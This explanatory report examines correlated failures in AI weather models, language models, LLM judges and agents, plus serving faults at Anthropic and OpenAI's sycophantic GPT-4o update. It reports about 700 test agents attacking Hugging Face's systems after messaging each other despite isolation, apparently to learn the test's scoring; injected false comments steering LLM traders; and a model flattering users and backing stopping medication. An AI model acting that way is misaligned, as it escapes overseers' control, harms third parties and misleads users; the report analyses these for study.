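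The baseline for the AI models was HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution model, which calculates the weather from physical equations. Over all of 2020, every AI model had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). All but Pangu-Weather also had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times, and the gap was largest in forecasts a few days ahead or less.

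The AI models also consistently erred toward less extreme weather. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too calm for wind records. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less.

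Some of these records were closer to the models' training data than others. The version of GraphCast that forecast 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, which included two years after the period used to define the records. A record for one place and month may also be ordinary weather elsewhere, and a model trained on that weather may be able to apply what it learned.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, another AI weather model. They cut every moment between 1979 and 2015 when air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the data. They made a control set of the same size by removing other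 moments at random. They trained five versions of the model on each set, from different random starting weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

Versions trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on everyday weather and weak cyclones. On the Category 5 storms, none of their forecasts reached the lowest pressure ERA5 recorded. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in training, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran each of the five versions from 51 slightly different starting conditions. All 255 forecasts kept the pressure above 980 hectopascals, while almost all of the control forecasts fell below 970, the threshold for Category 5.

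Training from five random starts gave no protection, because every version had the same gap in its data. This follows from Cohen and colleagues' argument that retraining helps with bad luck in training but not with missing examples. But when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, the versions trained on the remaining data still predicted intensification there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in other oceans. They did somewhat worse than versions trained on all the data.

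Sun and colleagues tested only one AI weather model, but they expect others to have the same limitation because developers train them in much the same way. AI models can also do poorly on events that aren't strong. Pangu-Weather predicts cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons (2025)* found that it did poorly on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

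### Shared direction and error correlation

Weather models that all forecast temperatures too low on the hottest days err in the same direction, but measuring the correlation between their errors requires counting how often they fail together.

Suppose three models each forecast temperatures 2 degrees too low on average on days with record heat, with normally distributed scatter that has a standard deviation of 1 degree. If a city issues a heat warning only when the forecast is at most 1 degree too low, each model misses 84% of those days. If the models' errors on those days are independent, their correlation is zero and the chance that all three miss is the product of their individual miss rates, or 60%.

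Over the whole year, however, the correlation between two models' errors is about 0.84 if record heat occurs on 1% of days and no model misses anything on other days. Record heat is a common cause of the errors, like the clinics' bad day. Averaging the three forecasts increases the number of misses, to 96% of records, because it reduces the scatter but not the 2-degree shortfall.

Zhang and colleagues show that several models err in the same direction. They also report that the AI models' forecasts of records are positively correlated with one another, and infer that the models tend to make errors on the same events. The correlation does not establish this, because they calculated it between yes-or-no forecasts that a record would be broken, not between errors. Two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1 without making any errors. Imperfect models can also have highly correlated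 forecasts without ever missing the same record. If two models raise no false alarms and each misses a different quarter of the records, the correlation between their forecasts is about 0.67.

The models may well miss the same records, because they share training data and err in the same direction. The published correlation doesn't establish this, but a count of the records that each pair of models missed together would.

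Sun and colleagues come closer to observing joint failure, since all five versions missed the strength of every storm. But if failure means not reaching the observed pressure, those 20 storms alone are not enough to calculate an error correlation, because a correlation requires variation and the versions trained without strong storms failed every time.

### The 2026 replies

Several groups have since challenged the claim that AI models are worse at extremes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that Zhang and colleagues compared two different kinds of forecast. Developers train models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, and the average of all the possible outcomes does this best. HRES produces one possible course of the weather.

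Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 34 or 40 degrees. A forecaster who minimises squared error will predict 37. If a researcher looks only at days that reached 40, the forecasts will seem 3 degrees too low, although they were as good as the available information allowed. Several models can therefore err in the same direction on days selected this way, even if they have no trouble with unfamiliar weather.

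This can't be the whole explanation for HRES's advantage, however. A single run that forecast 34 or 40 degrees by chance would also be 3 degrees too cool on average on the hot days, and its root-mean-square error would be larger, at 4.2 degrees instead of 3. To do better on those days, HRES must either have had better information about them or tended to forecast temperatures that were too high. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out the second possibility by also selecting days on which the forecasts, rather than the observations, broke the record, and HRES still did better.

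Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 runs with two newer AI models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, which also produce many possible forecasts for each day. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every run of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Three days ahead, the AI models' probabilities for record heat also had squared errors 24% and 21% lower than the physics-based ensemble's.

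When a record temperature is hotter than all 50 runs in ECMWF's ensemble, the runs have failed together. ECMWF starts them from slightly different conditions so that they will cover what might happen, but they share one model of the atmosphere, and small changes at the start do not correct its faults. A simple statistical correction, fitted to earlier forecasts, cut these misses to 9–16%, though the corrected ensemble then predicted records too often.

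Older AI models' forecasts may also contain more information about extremes than their raw errors suggest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events (2026)* compared how informative forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES were, and GraphCast and FuXi did best in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. A forecast can be informative even if it is consistently wrong. A forecaster who notices that a model predicts 37 whenever the true value will be 40 can add 3, but if the model predicts 39 for both 40 and 45, the forecaster cannot tell from the prediction which is coming.

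The results also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues checked forecasts against the starting conditions of HRES, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When they used ERA5 as the reference instead, the AI models lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble predicted some night-time records better. As with the ambiguous program specification, some of the failures depend on which reference is treated as correct. Testing against ERA5 also can't reveal any errors in ERA5 that models learned from training on it.

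Weather stations offer a partly independent check. At 5,778 stations, the AI models missed 50–52% of heat records completely, and the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%. All of the forecasts did much worse against station thermometers than against gridded data, and the AI models' lead was smaller.

The newer evidence on heat favours the AI models, but it covers one variable in one year, and Wessel and colleagues say it does not rule out limits on extrapolation. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 cyclones and found that the two newer models already in operational use outperformed the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. This does not contradict the results of Sun and colleagues, because they deliberately removed strong storms from the training data.

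Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the newer kind of model would probably struggle too, since it trains on the same ERA5 data. In conference slides from May 2026, they said their evaluation of such models was still under way. According to Physics World, Zhang said that big technology companies have not made some of the latest models public, which makes independent tests harder.

### Physics-based models as a fallback

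Even if AI models now do better on average and on heat records, a physics-based model can still be a valuable fallback. It uses equations of motion and heat to calculate how the atmosphere changes, so it can forecast a storm stronger than any in ERA5 without extrapolating from examples. Its errors come from other sources, such as coarse resolution or a poor approximation of how clouds form. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, different inputs may be difficult for the two methods.

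A physics-based fallback can also reveal an error that nobody would otherwise notice. When FourCastNet was trained without strong storms, it predicted a moderate cyclone where a devastating one was coming, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. A forecaster who saw the fallback predict a much stronger storm would at least know to look more closely.

The protection gained from using both kinds of model depends on how often they fail together. Suppose the physics-based ensemble misses 40% of heat records and an AI ensemble misses 15%, roughly as in 2022. If the misses were independent, both ensembles would miss the same 6% of records. The overlap could also be as high as 15%, in which case the physics-based ensemble would catch none of the records the AI ensemble missed, or as low as zero. Wessel and colleagues report each system's misses separately, so their figures are compatible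 with any of these overlaps.

AI weather models also depend on physics-based systems. Most still start each forecast from a physics-based system's estimate of the current atmosphere. In the 2022 comparison, the AI models and the physics-based ensemble all started from ECMWF's estimates. If faulty satellite data corrupted such an estimate, a forecast and its fallback could both be wrong. AI models trained on ERA5 may also learn some faults of the older ECMWF physical model used to produce it. Developers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations, which would remove at least the shared starting point.

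A lack of physical equations may not be the main reason AI weather models fail. Sun and colleagues checked whether FourCastNet's storms obeyed the balance between wind and pressure found in real cyclones. Near the centre, the storms did not. Versions trained on strong storms obeyed it no better than those trained without them, yet predicted Category 5 storms far more successfully. Sun and colleagues conclude that the lack of strong storms in the training data mattered more than the missing physics.

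KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, quotes his co-author Sebastian Engelke as saying that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The 2022 heat results weaken this claim if it means that physics-based models forecast extremes better. The case for continuing to run both kinds of model is unaffected, because it depends on whether they fail on different days.

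Some proposed improvements could reduce that difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes from physics-based models to the AI models' training data, and Sun and colleagues consider a similar approach promising. The simulations would supply storms and heatwaves that are missing from ERA5 because they have never happened. But if the physics-based model simulates those events badly, the AI model will learn the same mistakes, and the two will be more likely to fail together on the events for which forecasters need a second forecast.

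## Language models and agents that make the same mistakes

Developers of language models train on much of the same internet text and refine their models in similar ways, though they don't all use one dataset, as many makers of AI weather models do. A company that uses one developer's model to check another's may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects. Copies of one model have even more in common, and agents can also pass errors to one another in messages.

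### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

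When two models on Helm both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

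Matching errors matter to anyone who treats agreement between models as a sign that an answer is right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and a user accepts an answer only if both give it. If the models err independently and choose wrong options at random, 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, 9% are wrong. Requiring agreement still helps, because a single model is wrong 20% of the time, but the error rate among accepted answers is more than four times what it would be if the models erred independently.

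Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predict matching errors. Models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the only one that recorded it. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. If two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the fitted match rate is 13.5 points higher, even if they come from different companies.

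### Correcting for accuracy

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models agree when they choose the same option, so two different wrong answers count as disagreement. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with m options, chance agreement is

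a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)/(m−1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option. If the models give a probability for each option, CAPA uses those probabilities instead of only the top choice, so it distinguishes an answer given 51% probability from one given 99%.

For example, suppose two models choose the same option on 75% of four-option questions. If each is 80% accurate, chance agreement is about 65% and κ is 0.28. If each is 60% accurate, chance agreement is about 41% and κ is 0.57. Raw agreement is the same in both cases, but the less accurate pair exceeds the agreement expected from its accuracy by much more.

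Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and it also seemed to hold for a few models with a different architecture.

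Differences in question difficulty might also explain the trend. CAPA's chance baseline treats every question as equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs shows that variation in difficulty alone makes failures coincide. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubt this explanation. Kim and colleagues raise a related possibility, that better models choose some wrong answers because those answers are nearly right.

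Mistakes in the answer key could also produce a trend like this. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions, and every model gives the true answer to those. On the remaining questions, the models err independently and choose wrong options at random. Two models that each get 40% of the remaining questions wrong would give the same answer on 44% of the questions that both appear to miss. For two models that each get only 10% wrong, the figure would be 84%, because the key would be wrong on about three-quarters of the questions that both appear to miss. Measuring this effect would require checking by hand the questions that the best models all miss.

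### Models that judge other models

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Suppose a judge model is right on 80% of questions and marks another model's answer correct if it matches the judge's own. The other model is right on 60% of the questions, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge gives the model a score of 64%. A model that is better than the judge can get too low a score, because the judge marks it wrong on questions that only the judge missed.

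Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on written answers from 39 models, and every judge gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to its own. The relationship was weaker but still significant after they adjusted for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Choosing a judge from another company avoids the most obvious favouritism, but that judge may still make the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

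A panel of judges should help if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another, and found that the panel provided about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ, the variance formula makes n votes worth

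n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

independent ones. Nine votes are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a panel of a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes.

How often models make the same mistakes can depend on whether they are allowed to decline to choose. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) includes a test that required Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose a candidate. When two of them were both wrong, they made the same choice more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When models could decline, their errors matched less often than expected by chance. An employer who makes models choose between equally qualified candidates may therefore cause some of their shared errors.

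### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors (forecast minus outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0) was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

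Much of this correlation comes from the definition of error, which subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts. Suppose 40% of questions turn out "yes", and two forecasters guess independently and at random around 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the human range comes from a 2014 study, so it can't cover the same questions. A fairer test would compare the models with individual people on these 568 questions.

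The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by an average of between 7 and 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias. The Metaculus community's forecasts had about half the squared error of the best model's, even though the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

People who consult the models could also adopt their errors. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected if people were learning what was true. The test had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so it is weak evidence that people are not adopting the models' errors.

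These comparisons all predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, so we can't tell from them whether models' mistakes have continued to converge. They also use ordinary questions, and as with image classifiers, similarity on ordinary inputs may poorly predict similarity after a distribution shift.

### Two agents on the same model

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two agents on Mistral Small, a fairly small model. The first agent did part of a task and handed its output to the second. The two agents' errors had a correlation of 0.92. The researchers also tested how much changing the model helps.

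Bhardwaj and colleagues registered their hypotheses before running the experiment. A program scored the results, so a language model judge could not add to the correlation. The researchers then ran the second agent on Ministral 8B, from the same company, and on Gemma 3 12B, from Google, with 6,000 tasks each.

| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Error correlation | Odds ratio |
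|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 0.92 | about 780 |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 0.75 | about 130 |
| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 0.82 | about 110 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It is useful here because an error correlation can't reach 1 if two agents fail at different rates. Ministral failed so much more often than its partner that their error correlation could not have exceeded 0.79. The measured correlation of 0.75 is the lowest in the table, but it is close to that maximum.

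Measured by the odds ratio, changing the model considerably weakened the link between failures. Choosing the new model from another company made no reliable further difference, contrary to the registered prediction. But Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only one model of each kind, and they disclose that they decided to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the data. The replacement models also differed in ability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing its ability.

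Running the second agent on a different model gave little practical benefit. When the first agent failed, the second succeeded 8% of the time if it ran on the same model and 13% if it ran on Google's model. With Ministral it succeeded only 3% of the time, because Ministral was a weaker model, so it was a worse backup than another copy of the first model.

### Difficult tasks and bad handoffs

Copies of a model can have an error correlation of 0.92 without sharing weaknesses specific to that model. If 35% of the tasks are too hard for any model of this size, and each copy fails independently on 3% of the rest, their error correlation would also be 0.92.

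In the setups where the agents never saw each other's output, the odds ratio was about 155 for two copies of one model and 18 for models from different companies. These figures suggest that some tasks were hard for both models and that copies of one model share further weaknesses. In the handoff, the odds ratio for two copies was even higher, about 780, so the first agent's output probably strengthened the link. But the setups may differ in other ways, and Bhardwaj and colleagues don't claim to have separated the causes.

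In a smaller test, Grok 4.5, a much stronger model than Mistral Small, did the first part of the task and failed 1.7% of the time. The second agent, still running on Mistral Small, failed 5.9% of the time, compared with 37.2% when it followed another Mistral agent. It failed all 33 tasks that Grok failed. The second agent evidently depended heavily on what it received, so improving the first agent may help more than diversifying the second.

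The work is a preprint that covers only retail and financial tasks, and its experiments ran within about four hours on one day. The model in the main experiment failed more than a third of its tasks, and few companies would deploy an agent that unreliable. Stronger agents might share a larger or smaller fraction of their rarer failures.

### False information in a simulated market

Agents that never communicate can still read the same news. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tests this with language models that trade in a simulated market. A trader should buy when the price is below an asset's true value and sell when it is above. Seven models first responded to 64 trading scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and value, then measured how strongly the rest was correlated across models.

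More capable pairs of models were more correlated, but whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging many models' trades could at best halve the variance of the unexplained part, from 0.021 to 0.010, whereas independent errors would have cancelled out completely. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs provide weaker evidence than 21 separate observations would.

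In the simulated market, the true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each simulation mixed copies of one language model with traders who bought and sold at random. When the models received accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the market grew. Their agreement helped because they were all correcting the same mispricing.

The researchers then gave every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling the models to use a lower estimate. Suppose the true value is 120 and the price is 100. A trader who believes the comments estimates the value at about 92 to 96 and sells when it should buy. When every trader was a language model, the average gap between price and value reached five to seven times the baseline. Only 42% to 68% of trades moved the price toward the true value, whereas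 all of them did when the comments were neutral.

This is a clear example of one false input causing many agents to err together, but by design, the experiment gave every agent the same comments and the same instruction to act on them. Traders running on different models might have obeyed too, and copies of one model might have disagreed if they had read different news. Separating the effect of the shared model from that of the shared comments would require varying the two independently. The market also had simple pricing rules and only three runs per condition, so its figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in real markets.

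### The attack on Hugging Face

A real incident in July 2026 raises the same question about shared causes. OpenAI concluded in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that AI agents it was testing for skill in computer security had probably attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack.

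The agents may have joined because they tended to respond to the test in the same way, or because other agents persuaded them through messages. METR judged that their main motive was to learn how the test's scoring worked. This fits a shared disposition, since agents facing the same kind of scoring would have the same reason to investigate it. The messages show that influence was possible, but counting them isn't enough to determine how many agents would have joined without them.

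We can't tell from the number of agents that joined whether they decided independently or were recruited by other agents. If each had a 58% chance of joining on its own, about 700 of 1,200 would join, give or take 17. But if each had only a 1% chance, about 12 would join on their own, and their messages could have recruited the rest of the 700. Stopping the messages would have made almost no difference in the first case, but in the second it would have kept nearly all of them from joining.

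Repeated trials in a safe environment could distinguish these explanations. If agents decide independently, about the same share should join in every trial, whether or not they can communicate. If messages spread the behaviour, almost none might join in one trial and most in another, and few would join when they couldn't communicate. The July attack was a single event, so it can't show how much the share would vary from trial to trial. Roughly 500 agents didn't join, so whatever the agents had in common did not make every one of them take part.

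### When everyone relies on one model

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, described earlier, two firms can each gain by adopting an accurate shared algorithm, yet both end up worse off than if neither had adopted it. This example uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models they consider, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Three candidates are worth 300, 200 and 100 to either firm. A firm's own judgement ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

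| | Other firm uses its own judgement | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 224.1 | 222.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 227.7 | 223.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get 223.6. They would have got 224.1 if both had kept their own judgement. The loss is tiny, and it would disappear if the algorithm put the best candidate first 61% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under their conditions, there is always some accuracy at which this kind of loss occurs. They don't show that real hiring algorithms have that accuracy.

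Kim and colleagues tested the idea with real résumés and 20 language models. When every firm used the same model, the best applicants were less likely to find a job than when firms used different models. But the firms did best with the latest model from each developer, because those models' accuracy more than made up for their being more correlated than a random selection.

Bommasani and colleagues focus on job applicants. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified people. If their errors are independent, all five reject about one qualified applicant in 3,000, but if they use the same system, all five reject the same 20%. Bommasani and colleagues note that one vendor, HireVue, had 700 client companies, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100. These clients may use its tools differently, so they don't necessarily all reject the same people.

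Using different models may not do much to keep applicants from being rejected by every firm. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. With 20 different language models, about 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random and 75% if they had all used the same ranking. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job, so the figure is not a rate of wrongful exclusion.

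Hedden and Raghavan argue that we should look at who gets a job rather than who gets an interview. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. After one firm hires its favourite, the next hires from those who remain, so a candidate rejected by the first firm can still be hired by another. With three candidates and two jobs, a given candidate misses out in two of the six possible rankings if the firms share a ranking. If the firms rank separately, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also a third.

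Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people would be hired under a fixed pass mark if firms used different algorithms, but object that this assumes there are more jobs to fill. Their objection is good if the number of jobs is fixed. It works less well for loans, where that assumption can be reasonable because a bank that approves one person needn't turn away another. If every bank lends to anyone who passes its test, a creditworthy person has more chances of getting a loan when the tests differ.

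They also question whether a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole social group. If every available algorithm put some group last, sharing one would guarantee that a group lost out. But if no algorithm did, a shared one could never exclude a whole group, while a mixture still could by accident. A regulator may also find it easier to detect discrimination in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

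Some applicants would benefit from a shared algorithm. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applicants who found jobs got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from. Applying to many firms also gave people less of an advantage. With a shared model, someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

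Hedden and Raghavan find the argument about information more persuasive, which is that several algorithms can correct one another's mistakes and give unfamiliar kinds of candidates a chance. They reply that everyone could share a single algorithm that combines the others, though they doubt whether this is practical. The combined algorithm's value would also depend on how different its component algorithms were. Kohli's nine judges, for example, were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

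Even if the same number of people miss out each year, it can matter whether they are the same people. Suppose the 100 people compete for the 90 jobs again every year for ten years. With a fixed shared ranking, the same ten could be out of work for the whole decade. If the rankings varied independently from year to year, each person would be out of work for one year on average. Ten years without work for one person is probably more harmful than one year each for ten people, because savings run out and skills fade.

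Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm needn't stay fixed, since firms often experiment with the algorithms they use. Kathleen Creel, one of Bommasani's co-authors, proposes that individual firms randomise some of their decisions. This could stop the same people from being rejected every time without requiring each firm to build its own model, though some firms would then pass over candidates they believed were better.

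## Faulty updates and servers that affect many users at once

Copies of a language model can share weaknesses at release and acquire new ones when the developer changes the weights, the system prompt or the serving software. Users may then get worse answers to the same questions they asked the day before. Outsiders rarely see what changed, so much of the evidence comes from developers' own reports.

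### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why answers from Claude, the company's family of language models, got worse in August and early September 2025. The cause was three faults in the systems that ran the models.

Anthropic was preparing some servers for requests of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). From 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests to those servers, and the users got worse answers. At first, this affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

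Another fault corrupted the text of answers. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server draws one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Those servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer could have a Thai word in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

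The remaining fault appeared when Anthropic tried to fix an earlier one. Some TPU calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the system could rank different tokens as most probable, and the server sometimes dropped the most probable token. If "Paris" has a probability of 95% after "the capital of France is", a server that drops it must choose from the other 5%. Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it deployed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround. Removing the workaround exposed an error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

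The faults had little effect on customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. The corrupted text and the faulty shortcut did not affect them, and misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service. The same model on Amazon's service would therefore have been a good backup that month for a company that normally used Anthropic's own servers.

### How a low rate per request can mean many failures for a few users

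Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that if the wrong server answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. For example, suppose 1,000 users each have five conversations of 20 requests, and 0.8% of all requests go to the wrong server.

| | Each request routed separately | Each conversation stays on one server |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 800 | 800 |
| Users with at least one | about 550 | about 39 |
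| Average per affected user | 1.4 | about 20 |

The error rate per request is the same, but with perfectly sticky routing most affected users get bad answers for an entire conversation. Real routing was somewhere in between, since follow-ups were likely, but not certain, to reach the same server.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. If each message had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have had a 30% chance of this happening at least once after about 44 messages, and a 98% chance after 500. Someone coding with an agent can easily send hundreds of messages in a month, so the 30% figure suggests that the failures were concentrated on a minority of users. This isn't certain, because Anthropic hasn't published how many messages each user sent, and the 0.8% rate covers all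 Sonnet 4 requests, so the rate for Claude Code users may have been different.

The same calculation helps explain why Anthropic received contradictory reports, with some users complaining while others saw normal performance. If every user had sent 20 messages in the worst hour, independent routing would have misrouted at least one message for 97% of them. Perfectly sticky routing would have misrouted all 20 messages for 16% of users and none for the other 84%.

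Clustering can also make each bad answer more harmful. Anthropic says its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. But when a user asks Claude to check a bad answer, the same faulty server may handle the request. Starting a new conversation would probably have worked better than asking again, though few users could have known that.

### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

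In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) mentions a user who said on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

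This time the weights had changed. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals, then adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

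Suppose the main training signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and ratings have 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. A moderate change in the weighting can reverse which answer training favours, and every user gets the resulting model.

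Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, users' feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

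OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ratings can reveal a fault that annoys users, but users could approve of sycophantic answers that misled them. A larger trial with the same measures might therefore have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

### Counting the failures from a persistent fault

If a fault affects the same number of requests every day, then

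total failures = affected requests per day × days until detection and repair.

If the number of failures per day changes, the total is the sum of the daily numbers. For example, suppose Sonnet 4 received a million requests a day (Anthropic doesn't publish the real figure). At a rate of 0.8%, the routing error would have misrouted 192,000 requests in the 24 days from 5 to 29 August. It would have misrouted more than that in the next six days, before the fix, if the rate then averaged above 3.2%. This is quite possible, since the rate peaked at 16%, so Anthropic might have prevented most of the failures by finding the error a week earlier.

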